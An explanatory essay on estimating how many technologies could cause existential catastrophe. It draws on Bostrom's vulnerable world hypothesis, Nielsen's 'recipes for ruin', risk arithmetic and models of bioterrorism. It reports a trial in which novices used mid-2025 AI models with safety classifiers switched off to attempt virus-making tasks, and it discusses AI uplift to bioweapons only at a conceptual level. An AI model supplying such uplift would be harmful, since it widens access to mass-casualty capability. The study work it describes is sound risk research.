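# How many technologies could cause an existential catastrophe, and what follows from not knowing

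## What is being counted

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or the permanent loss of most of its long-term potential. Some technologies might give people, states or machines the power to cause one. Nuclear weapons are the usual example, and writers have added engineered pathogens, self-replicating nanotechnology and advanced artificial intelligence. Nobody knows how many such powers are possible, partly because there is little evidence and partly because "how many" has no clear meaning until someone settles what qualifies and what counts as a single power.

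### Catastrophes and powers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A later paper, *Existential Risk*, narrows the first half of this definition to premature extinction. The word "premature" matters because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down, so the catastrophe would be dying out early.

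Extinction alone is too narrow a test. Greaves gives cases it would miss, in which people survive but lose most of what the future could have held. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilization. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

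Requiring permanence also excludes many disasters. In 2002 Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as a disaster from which humanity could eventually recover. He excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan on similar grounds, though it would be terrible for the cities attacked. But nobody can observe permanence in advance. Greaves points out that if the definition depends on how much of the future's value an event actually destroys, no one can be certain beforehand which events qualify. Even someone living under a new world dictatorship could not be sure that it qualified, since the regime might fall in fifty years. The definition therefore makes the count somewhat uncertain even before anyone examines particular technologies.

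An *existential-scale power* is a technological capability whose use, misuse or failure could cause an existential catastrophe. This excludes asteroids and natural diseases, although both are on Bostrom's 2002 list of dangers. Let N be the number of existential-scale powers that are possible and within reach of continued technological development, whether or not anyone has discovered them. N excludes any doomsday device that no amount of intelligence would ever find, because such a device endangers nobody. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) remarks in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that most possible technologies will never be discovered, because the space of possible objects is far too large to search.

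A separate quantity, the *chance per power* (p), is the probability that a power, once reached, leads to catastrophe, given the controls and defences in place. Nuclear weapons, if they qualify at all, add one to N however well or badly governments guard them, but how well they are guarded affects p. An *uncontrolled power* is one for which restraint, policing, agreement and defence together still leave a substantial chance of catastrophe.

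### In hand, named, unimagined

When counting technologies that could cause an existential catastrophe, it is easy to confuse those humanity already has, those people have named as possible, and those that are possible but that nobody has thought of.

Even the number of existing technologies that could cause an existential catastrophe is uncertain. The most obvious candidate is the nuclear arsenals of the great powers. Bostrom argued in 2002 that all-out nuclear war counts as an existential risk as long as nobody can be sure it wouldn't exterminate humankind, but he did not say outright that it would. He noted that the climatic effects of such a war were poorly known, that future arms races might produce bigger arsenals than the Cold War did, and that civilization might collapse even if some people survived.

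A *candidate* is a technology that someone has proposed as an existential-scale power, even if it turns out not to be one. In 1942, for example, Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. His colleagues' calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. Bostrom still calls that test the first man-made existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time, and there was some doubt then. His approach is sensible for making decisions but not for counting, because igniting the atmosphere was never possible and so never added to N.

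The count also includes powers nobody has imagined. Bostrom divided his 2002 list into four categories of disaster and included "something unforeseen" in each. He thought it foolish to be confident that people had already anticipated every significant risk. Such an entry could stand for no technologies or for several hundred. Nielsen gives a reason not to assume there are none. Two inert lumps of metal, each small enough for a person to carry, can destroy a city if someone brings them together fast enough, and he observes that this idea would sound absurd to anyone who had not learned a good deal of physics.

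Put as a sum,

N = H + R + U

where H is the number of powers in hand, R the number of candidates not yet in hand that are real, and U the number of unimagined powers. What anyone can actually look up is the number of candidates, which is a different thing from R. Suppose a list names nuclear weapons and nineteen technologies that do not yet exist. The list is consistent with N = 1, if nuclear weapons qualify, the other nineteen are false alarms and nothing else is out there. It is equally consistent with N = 500. Anyone who reports the length of the list as the number of dangers has assumed, probably without noticing, that every candidate is real and that U is zero.

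### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the best-known picture of the problem. It compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A *black ball* would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful technology policy. No one can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

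In this original version, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. This is unrealistic, and later in the paper Bostrom adds clues to the colour and links between the balls.

Nuclear weapons illustrate the difference between a gray ball and a black one. Bostrom imagines a history in which physicists of the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He doubts that civilization would have survived in any recognizable form. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make, so he calls the actual invention a gray ball.

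The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is, informally, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's more exact version runs as follows: if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. A world is in that condition when it has three features:

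- States have only a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has only a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving problems of coordination between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
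- Motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual", in Bostrom's phrase) would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The present world fits the description. The hypothesis is conditional on development continuing and the default condition persisting, so it does not mean that civilization is doomed. A world with a black ball in its urn might still survive by changing how it polices and governs itself.

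Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. This is a weaker position than the imagery suggests, since someone who thought the hypothesis more likely false than true could accept it.

The hypothesis is also true whether there is one black ball or a thousand, so a successful argument for it establishes only that there is at least one.

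Black balls and existential-scale powers also differ. A black ball must make devastation extremely likely by default, whereas an existential-scale power need only be capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Nuclear arsenals could therefore belong in N while remaining gray. Nielsen's term *recipe for ruin* is narrower in that it covers only simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable technologies that could end humanity or at least do catastrophic harm. The bomb made of glass and a battery would qualify, unlike a superpower's missile fleet.

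Bostrom's wording also refers to "a set of capabilities", so the danger might come from several gray balls held at once, which is easy to miss when picturing single coloured balls. Nielsen emphasizes this possibility more than Bostrom does. He thinks the hypothesis is about collections of technologies, which he calls "technia", because the destructive power of any one technology depends on the others around it. For example, fire is much less of a threat to a city with fire-retardant materials, fire engines and building laws.

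### Why the count depends on how one counts

The number of technologies that count depends on how much harm is required. An event meets Bostrom's main definition of devastation if it kills 15 per cent of the world's people, cuts global GDP by more than half for over a decade, or does comparable harm. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Even the Great Depression cut the world's output by no more than about 15 per cent, and economies regained most of the loss fairly quickly.

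That threshold is very high by historical standards but low for an existential catastrophe. A pathogen that killed a fifth of humanity would meet it, yet the survivors might rebuild within a century or two. Bostrom also describes a stricter variant of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is an existential catastrophe. He sets the threshold lower in his main version because he wants to know whether the outcome would be bad enough to justify drastic policing and much stronger world government, and he thinks something short of extinction would be. N is defined by the stricter standard. The looser one includes more technologies, so an argument that the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's main sense may have no bearing on N.

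The count also depends on how broadly "technology" is defined. Bostrom uses the word to cover scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and memes as well as machines. His definition includes many more things than one limited to devices and organisms.

Grouping is a worse problem, because there is no neutral way to do it. "Engineered pathogens" could count as one item or thousands. In Bostrom's 2002 list of routes to sudden extinction, nanotechnology appears twice, once for deliberate misuse and once for accidents, while genetically engineered organisms get a single entry. The heading "physics disasters" covers a collapse of the vacuum, the creation of strangelets (a hypothetical form of nuclear matter) and a small black hole that swallows the Earth. These have little in common except that a particle accelerator might cause them. A reader who counted headings would get a different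 total from one who counted mechanisms.

How finely technologies are divided matters as soon as someone combines N with p. Suppose that engineered pathogens, counted as one technology, have a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. Dividing them into ten equally dangerous, independent families raises N from one to ten but doesn't make the world more dangerous. Each family must therefore have a chance of about 1.05 per cent, since 1 − (1 − 0.0105)^10 is roughly 0.10. But someone who took the ten from one author and the 10 per cent from another would compute 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, most of which comes from relabelling.

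One reasonable approach is to group powers by what it would take to control them. If supervising the firms that synthesize DNA would stop every engineered pathogen, the pathogens can be counted as one power, but if each needs its own vaccine, it is better to count thousands. Some technologies are hard to count even this way. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that part of the danger of artificial superintelligence is that it lowers the barriers to making other dangerous technologies, which makes it awkward to count as a single item.

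The count also depends on circumstances. Nielsen at first thought that the laws of physics and a civilization's existing technology determined whether recipes for ruin exist, but later decided that this was too simple. Whether a molecule can set off a pandemic depends in part on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. That is partly an accident of history, so a pathogen that would be ruinous in one century could be a nuisance in another.

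He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in inert oxide. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would find the idea of a planet-wide blaze implausible. Once they understood enough chemistry, they might be able to start one with just a little oxygen and an intense spark. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the planet is only an illustration of how a spark that is harmless in one world could be catastrophic in another.

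Bostrom gives a real example of the same kind. The European inventions that made it possible to cross oceans and project force abroad could count as a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, though not for Europe. He also says that a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause destruction, and closes if an affordable defence arrives. N therefore has a value only for a given threshold, a given grouping of technologies and a given state of the world.

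Even with all of that fixed, nobody knows the number, and people tend to draw one of two conclusions from this. Some infer that it is probably small, perhaps zero. Nielsen calls a similar view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its own end near-inevitable, even with policing and governance as they are. He says that he held this view implicitly for most of his life, and that many technology enthusiasts accept it as obvious without arguing for it. Others infer that the number is probably large, because the space of possible inventions is enormous and people have explored very little of it.

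## Why one uncontrolled power is enough

Both of those inferences assume that humanity is fairly safe if N is small and in trouble if N is large. That would be right if each power carried about the same chance of catastrophe. But humanity has to survive every power it reaches, so a world with one badly controlled power can be far more dangerous than a world with ten that governments manage well.

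### The arithmetic

Suppose humanity reaches N powers, and write p₁ for the chance that one of them leads to catastrophe, p₂ for the chance that another does, and so on up to p_N. If the powers are independent (how one turns out has no bearing on the others), the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the separate chances of survival. The total risk is what remains:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

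If ten powers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.99^10, or about 90.4 per cent, so the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. If nine of the ten are instead under perfect control and the tenth has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 50 per cent, about five times as high, although N is ten in both cases. Removing the nine controlled powers from the second case would reduce N to one without changing the risk.

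One uncontrolled power is enough to make the risk high, so a small N doesn't imply safety. A large N can make the risk high even if no single power stands out. Sixty-nine independent powers with a 1 per cent risk each also give a total risk of about 50 per cent, and five hundred give more than 99 per cent.

Because one uncontrolled power is enough, reducing a larger risk also does more good than reducing a smaller one by the same number of percentage points. If one power poses a 50 per cent risk and another a 10 per cent risk, humanity has a 45 per cent chance of surviving both. Taking ten points off the larger risk raises that to 54 per cent. Taking ten points off the smaller one, which removes it entirely, raises it only to 50 per cent, because the other power still causes a catastrophe half the time. The philosopher Adam Elga, in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that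 this effect is modest when humanity has a better than 90 per cent chance of surviving each risk. With risks of 10 and 1 per cent, for instance, taking a point off the larger raises the chance of survival by 0.99 of a point, and taking a point off the smaller raises it by 0.90, so the worst-controlled power matters much more than the others only if the risk it poses is large.

Real powers are unlikely to be independent, since the same wars, governments and laboratories affect many of them. But the main conclusion doesn't require independence. Suppose ten powers each have a 10 per cent chance.

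- If a single underlying factor decides everything, so that either all ten would lead to catastrophe or none would, the total risk is 10 per cent.
- If they are independent, it is about 65 per cent.
- If the failures never coincide, so that every possible future contains exactly one of them, the chances simply add up, and the total is 100 per cent.

The total risk of catastrophe is at least as large as the largest risk from any single power, and at most the sum of the risks from each power, capped at 100 per cent. So if one power has a 50 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, the total risk is at least 50 per cent, however many other powers there are and however they are linked.

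Links between risks can lower the total risk as well as raise it. If each p is held fixed, failures that cluster in the same futures lower the total, because they leave more futures with no failure at all. Links do harm when they raise the individual chances. The reference entry *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change, which may pose only a small existential risk in itself but could increase international tensions and so trigger an AI race. An estimate of the danger from AI that assumed a calm world would then have put p too low.

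### How a power escapes control

Bostrom divides civilizational vulnerabilities into four types, according to who does the damage and why. His standard of devastation is looser than existential catastrophe, so the damage from any type might fall short of one. The types still help explain how control fails, because different controls fail in each.

Bostrom's example of destruction becoming too easy (Type-1) is "easy nukes", a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. He imagines what Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have faced if such a bomb were possible. Szilard would see that he must keep the idea secret, but other physicists would eventually discover it. If he asked them to stop publishing without explaining why, few would listen, and explaining would spread the secret. If he persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics outside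 guarded laboratories, dismissed researchers would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would also find the answer independently. The government could try to confiscate glass and batteries instead, but shards of glass would remain scattered around for decades, and civilization can hardly do without metal.

In the optimistic version of this history, many cities are still lost, and the survivors live under constant surveillance, where anyone found with forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. People would remember the secret or rediscover it, so a recovering civilization would be in danger again as soon as it could make sheet glass and electric current. The devastation might therefore become permanent, though Bostrom doesn't argue that it would.

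Easy nukes are dangerous because of the apocalyptic residual, the few people willing to destroy civilization. Bostrom thinks it plausible, though he gives no data, that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and can't be deterred. That would be more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. They wouldn't have to conspire, since a few hundred people acting separately, for reasons ranging from ideological hatred to mental illness, could each destroy a city.

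How many such people it takes depends on how much harm each can do. Bostrom compares two cases in which a team of five semi-skilled people works for a year. In "moderately easy nukes" the team builds one bulky bomb, and most cities would probably escape. The team in "moderately easy bio-doom" produces a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release. One successful team anywhere would be enough in that case, and he expects civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

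For the same reason, he has little hope of removing the danger by making people less destructive. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that the number of attackers a new technology would require is unknown and could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a range of three orders and 5 per cent of a range of six.

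Malice isn't necessary either. If many people can each act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous design, and each judges separately whether it is wise, then someone in a large enough group will misjudge and act. Bostrom and others call this the unilateralist's curse.

Other powers remain uncontrolled even though very few actors hold them. Bostrom's example is the "safe first strike" (Type-2a), in which technology gives powerful states a reason to use weapons they already have. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, largely because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. Strategists widely credit this with making the Cold War more stable. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, that one explosion could destroy other warheads over a much larger radius, and that missile launches had been hard to detect.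 Whoever struck first would then have survived relatively unharmed, or might have believed so. Two governments that both wanted peace could have gone to war out of fear, and policing individuals would not have prevented it.

In a third kind of case (Type-2b), the catastrophe comes from many small harms, and no one could cause it alone. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, in which ordinary emissions lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Each driver or factory would add very little to the total. He guesses that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of income might lead half the world's population to take part in something ruinous.

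*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a related process, in which AI-driven disruptions gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and social trust until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. Such a collapse is hard to include in a count of dangerous powers. If twenty technologies each did a little of the damage, someone examining them one at a time might conclude that none could cause an existential catastrophe, even though they caused one together.

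The last type is the hidden accident (Type-0), in which a technology has a danger its developers miss. Bostrom counts a case as Type-0 only if the developers would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they believed the benefits outweighed the risks. He thinks such accidents are usually very unlikely, but points out that careful calculations can be wrong, as they were for the yield of the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. Deterrence and treaties can't help against a danger nobody has noticed. More caution might help, provided less cautious people don't then develop the technology themselves.

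### One power in many hands

Bostrom's "within a few years" is a guess. John Sotos tried to calculate a figure using a simple model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019).

Let E be the number of people able to release a pathogen that would end civilization, and let P be the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Each holder refrains for a year with probability 1 − P. If they act independently, the chance that all of them refrain for y years is

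survival = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The median lifetime is when this falls to one half, which for small P is about 0.7/(EP) years. It depends only on the product of E and P, so a thousand times as many holders, each a thousandth as likely to act, would give the same median.

For E, Sotos used a count of about 180,000 authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. If each has a one in ten million chance per year of destroying civilization, civilization's median lifetime is about 39 years. If the chance is one in a hundred million, it is about 390 years. Even the higher rate is very low. The whole group would produce an attack about once every 56 years on average, and a survey of its members would almost certainly find nobody who intended one.

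The share of civilizations still surviving halves again with every further median lifetime, so after 80 of them only about one in 2^80, or roughly one in 10^24, would remain. Sotos proposes this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations if the universe has had room and time for so many. But the calculation holds E and P constant throughout. With a median of 390 years, 80 medians is about 31,000 years, and it is hard to believe that a civilization would live with such a danger for that long without changing anything.

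Sotos's model also treats every attack as terminal. Cooper had argued similarly in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) that every space-faring community will learn to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. But Cooper's model gives a mean span of 8,000 years, because it does not treat every attack as terminal. (When the yearly risk is constant, a mean is only about 44 per cent longer than a median, which explains little of the gap between this figure and Sotos's median of 39 years.) If one attack in a hundred were terminal in Sotos's model, his 39 years would become about 3,900. Nobody has evidence about what the fraction would be, and it matters as much as E or P.

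### How many people could do it

The proxy for E is weak. Writing a biomedical paper doesn't show that someone could create a pandemic. An author may have run the statistics or recruited the patients, while a highly skilled technician may never publish anything. More fundamentally, E is meant to count people who hold an existential-scale power, and there may be no one who can create a pathogen able to end civilization. In that case E is zero today, however many biologists there are. Sotos's calculation is better read as an estimate of what would happen after such a power became available to everyone in the field.

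Another problem with P is that the model gives every holder a fresh draw each year, so the risk keeps accumulating even if the same 180,000 people stay in place. Apocalyptic intent may be more like a lasting trait that few people ever have. If one person in a million has it, the chance that at least one of 180,000 holders does is about 16 per cent, and that figure rises only as new people enter the field or existing ones change. But people with destructive aims may seek out the skills they need. Nielsen notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attempted chemical and biological attacks in the 1990s, had more than 10,000 recruits at its height, some with considerable scientific training.

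E would be much larger if untrained people could do the work. If one person in a thousand worldwide could do it, E would be about eight million, and at a yearly chance of one in ten million per person, the median lifetime would be less than a year. Some researchers worry that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could raise E by coaching novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether such coaching works.

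The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these people, 76 had only the internet, and 77 also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent), so AI gave no significant benefit.

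That result is weaker than it sounds, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

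So mid-2025 models did not turn novices into virologists, but they quite likely provided a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them are changing. The result also has little bearing on Sotos's 180,000, who are not novices. And even a participant who completed every task would have been far from holding an existential-scale power, because the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work.

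### What could keep the risk low

If some power has a large p, the total risk is at least that large. But the argument doesn't establish that an uncontrolled power exists. Someone can accept every step and still think p is tiny for every power humanity will reach.

The record of bioterrorism gives some support to that view. A 2022 article in CTC Sentinel, the terrorism journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, judged that such attacks have been rare and are likely to remain so, and that the COVID-19 pandemic had improved some terrorists' capabilities modestly at most. The cult Aum Shinrikyo was unusually capable, but its attacks killed dozens of people and came nowhere near ending civilization. Nielsen takes the cult as evidence that some groups do want an apocalypse. He argues that most of them have so far been incompetent, and that artificial superintelligence could supply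 the competence. The rarity of past attacks is good evidence about what people do with the tools they have had, but much weaker evidence about what the same people would do if the work became easy.

There is also a reason to distrust any large p. If someone estimates the danger of many technologies and then picks the highest estimate, that estimate is likely to be too high, a bias statisticians call the optimizer's curse. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* applies this to rankings of existential threats with a simple simulation, and finds a median overestimate for the top threat of more than 50,000-fold. That factor depends on assumptions about how noisy the estimates are and, according to the post, could be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction. It therefore deserves little weight, but the upward bias is still a real concern for an argument that depends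 on the single largest p.

Even imperfect defences lower p. In Sotos's model, a police force that stopped 99 per cent of attacks would lengthen the median lifetime a hundredfold. A defence that arrives in time also shortens the period of danger. A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 50 per cent over 69 years, but only 9.6 per cent if a cure or countermeasure ends it after ten. Nielsen thinks the best reply to his own worries is that societies usually notice problems while they are small and respond, as they did to the ozone hole with the Montreal Protocol.

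He doubts that this will keep working, because capabilities may arrive faster than institutions can adapt, and defence may be harder than attack. Bostrom has a similar concern about timing. International agreements can take decades to negotiate, while a blog post explaining how to misuse a new laboratory result could leave only hours or days to respond. How much defences lower p therefore depends heavily on how much warning people get. Defences are much more likely to be ready in time for a danger that emerges over thirty years of visible research than for one that follows from a single surprising paper.

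A single institution might also control several powers at once, so that humanity doesn't have to succeed separately with each. Suppose that ten powers, each with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, all depend on one inspection system, and that they lead to catastrophe only if it fails. The total risk is then 10 per cent instead of 65. Bostrom thinks that very effective policing combined with effective global governance would be enough to stabilize most vulnerabilities, though by his own definition a hidden accident can happen even in a well-coordinated world. His most extreme illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that films and records them continuously while software looks for signs of an attack. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

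If the shared institution fails, humanity is exposed to all ten powers at once, and the institution could itself be the catastrophe. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology that captured it might never allow an alternative. If there were a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, independent of the chance that inspection fails, the total risk in the example would be about 14.5 per cent, still far below the 65 per cent from ten separate dangers. If the chance of tyranny were 70 per cent, the total risk would be 73 per cent, and humanity would be safer facing the ten dangers separately.

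## Arguments from the nature of technology

That arithmetic doesn't show that a badly controlled power exists. Some writers have tried to find out whether one does by reasoning about technology in general rather than about particular devices. Such an argument would be very useful if it worked, because it would cover powers nobody has imagined as well as those people already worry about.

### Why there might be many

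The simplest argument is that the range of things people could make is so huge, and so little explored, that it would be surprising if nothing in it could end civilization. A genetic sequence 10,000 letters long, roughly the length of a small virus's genome, can take 4^10,000 forms. That number has about 6,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. People have made or studied almost none of these sequences, and they have barely started on the possible molecules, materials and machines.

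But a huge space of possible designs needn't contain many dangerous ones. The number of dangerous designs is the total number of designs multiplied by the fraction that are dangerous, and nobody knows that fraction. It could be one in a million or one in 10^7,000. In the second case, the expected number of dangerous sequences of that length would be practically zero. Even a million deadly sequences might all be variants of one pathogen that a single vaccine would stop, and so add only one to N. N also excludes technologies that people will never develop.

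Nielsen's partial answer to this last point is that people don't search at random. His example is ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes oceans, though he doesn't suggest that it is likely to exist. Water molecules have been rearranging by chance for billions of years, but so many arrangements are possible that only an infinitesimal fraction have occurred. Someone who understood water deeply could concentrate on the arrangements most likely to cause trouble. So the fact that something has never happened in nature is only weak evidence that a laboratory couldn't make it happen.

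Deep understanding also tends to enable harm as well as benefit. In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, Nielsen (2023) imagines an oracle that understands all possible science and technology, and wonders what dangerous things it could help people make along with the wonderful ones. He worries because the deepest theories are also the most general. Relativity and quantum mechanics helped lead to the transistor and medical breakthroughs, but also to the hydrogen bomb. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann made a similar point. Von Neumann thought it was "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together.

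This is a good reason to doubt that humanity can pursue only the safe parts of science, but a weaker reason to think that N is large, because a general theory could have many harmful uses that all fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

Defence may also cost much more than attack, because a defender has to protect everyone all the time and an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a pathogen costs $100,000 to make and protection against it costs $100 per person. Protecting eight billion people would then cost $800 billion, eight million times as much as the attack. Bostrom allows that some dangers of this sort may be permanent, because destruction would keep its advantage even after technology had developed about as far as it can. Yet $800 billion is less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and far more people would want to pay for the defence than for the attack. Defence can therefore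 succeed even when it costs far more than attack, as long as a defence exists and there is time to deploy it.

There are some precedents in the history of life on Earth. Nielsen points out that the first self-replicating organisms transformed the planet, and that photosynthesis, about 2.4 billion years ago, filled the air with oxygen and killed most of what was then alive. Bostrom cites research on species that may have died out because of their own adaptations, for instance by specializing so narrowly that they could no longer live outside their habitat. These cases show that a new kind of chemistry or behaviour can be ruinous without anyone intending it. But oxygen built up over millions of years, so a technological civilization would have had plenty of time to respond.

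Nielsen thinks that if discovery continues under present institutions, people will probably find recipes for ruin. He doesn't argue for this in detail, and says that would require conveying an entire culture. He suspects that opinions depend heavily on training. Physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce violent surprises, so they expect more of them, while economists have much less sense of what surprises matter might hold. He also warns that many firm believers in the danger get their intuitions from science fiction, which only has to be plausible as fiction. These differences in background may well explain why people disagree, but they give an outsider no way to tell whose intuitions are better.

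### The planet with magnesium sand

Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand and carbon dioxide illustrates how a danger could stay hidden until a civilization learned enough to trigger it. Each grain has an oxide coat, formed when the air contained a little oxygen, that protects the metal inside. Carbon dioxide is good at putting out fires, so ordinarily nothing burns.

Once somebody ignites a grain through its coat, the magnesium burns hot enough to break up the surrounding carbon dioxide, which had always prevented fires, and keeps burning with the oxygen. The heat ignites the neighbouring grains. If the sand is widespread enough, the fire consumes everything in its path.

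Before they understood the chemistry, the inhabitants would have had what looked like excellent evidence of safety, since nobody in their history had seen a fire. They would also have had no small-scale warning unless the first discoverer happened to be working with a few grains in a sealed container, because a first experiment outdoors would have started the final fire.

Nielsen has not fully worked out the details, and there are reasons to doubt them. Magnesium reacts so readily that on Earth it occurs almost entirely in compounds, so it is hard to see how a planet could have deserts of the pure metal. Lightning and meteorites would also have struck the sand throughout the planet's history, so the story works only if there was never enough oxygen for the sand to burn when they did.

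Even if the chemistry is right, Nielsen's planet shows only that such a world is conceivable. We can just as easily imagine a second planet where the sand is ordinary silica and a planet-wide fire is impossible. Before they learned chemistry, the inhabitants of the two planets would have had the same evidence about fire and could not have told from it which planet they lived on. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks an unsuspected danger of this size is impossible, but it doesn't make it any more likely that Earth has one.

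### Why there might be few

The opposing view is the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to develop capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable. Nielsen thinks of this hypothesis and the vulnerable world hypothesis as lying on a continuum with many positions between them, and he chose not to define the first as simply the denial of the second.

A friendly world in this sense could still be quite dangerous. Suppose humanity will reach ten independent powers, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. The total risk is about 40 per cent, so catastrophe is far from inevitable, and the Friendly World Hypothesis could be true even though N is ten. Inferring from the hypothesis that N is small therefore requires a further argument.

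One such argument is that great destruction requires scarce materials, large organizations or long effort. Nuclear weapons fit this argument well. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, and Bostrom notes that 73 years after Hiroshima only nine states had nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one.

Nielsen shows that destructive energy is cheap, so its cost is not the explanation. An explosion of one kilotonne releases a little over 4 trillion joules. A kilowatt hour of electricity is almost 4 million joules and costs roughly 5 cents wholesale, so the same energy bought as electricity would cost only about $50,000. Real weapons cost even less per kilotonne. A Brookings Institute study put the cost of the American B83 bomb, which yields up to 1.2 megatonnes, at $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including research and testing. This is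 about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars.

The difficulty of making plutonium and highly enriched uranium limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Not all destructive technologies have such a barrier, and better technology could lower this one. Bostrom advises against research on using lasers to separate uranium isotopes, because any method that needed less energy or a smaller plant would make it easier for nuclear weapons to spread. Scarcity of materials also gives little protection against pathogens, which replicate using material from their victims' bodies.

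Scarcity mostly affects who holds a power, and therefore p. A weapon that only a superpower could afford still adds one to N if it could cause an existential catastrophe. So the argument supports a small number of recipes for ruin, which are cheap and easy by definition, much more than it supports a small N.

Technology may also stop advancing before it becomes much more dangerous. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes that nobody has noticed other civilizations because their technology is fairly mundane. It points to slower growth in the performance of the fastest supercomputers and to a fall in American energy use per person since 1979, and it argues that technology must eventually reach a fundamental limit even if the present slowdown is temporary. A limit would cap the number of technological powers within reach. But nobody knows whether it lies above or below the level at which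 civilization can destroy itself, and supercomputer performance and energy use are poor guides to that, since designing a pathogen takes very little energy.

Many dangers also appear at small scale first, as the ozone hole did, and Nielsen adds that a worse threat tends to produce a stronger response. Early warning works well for harms that grow with the effort people put in, such as pollution, because the early stages are visible and survivable, but it works badly for anything that spreads by itself once started, because the small version quickly becomes the large one. Like scarcity, early warning lowers p but not N, unless it prompts a defence so good that the technology can no longer cause a catastrophe.

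### Whether every danger has an antidote

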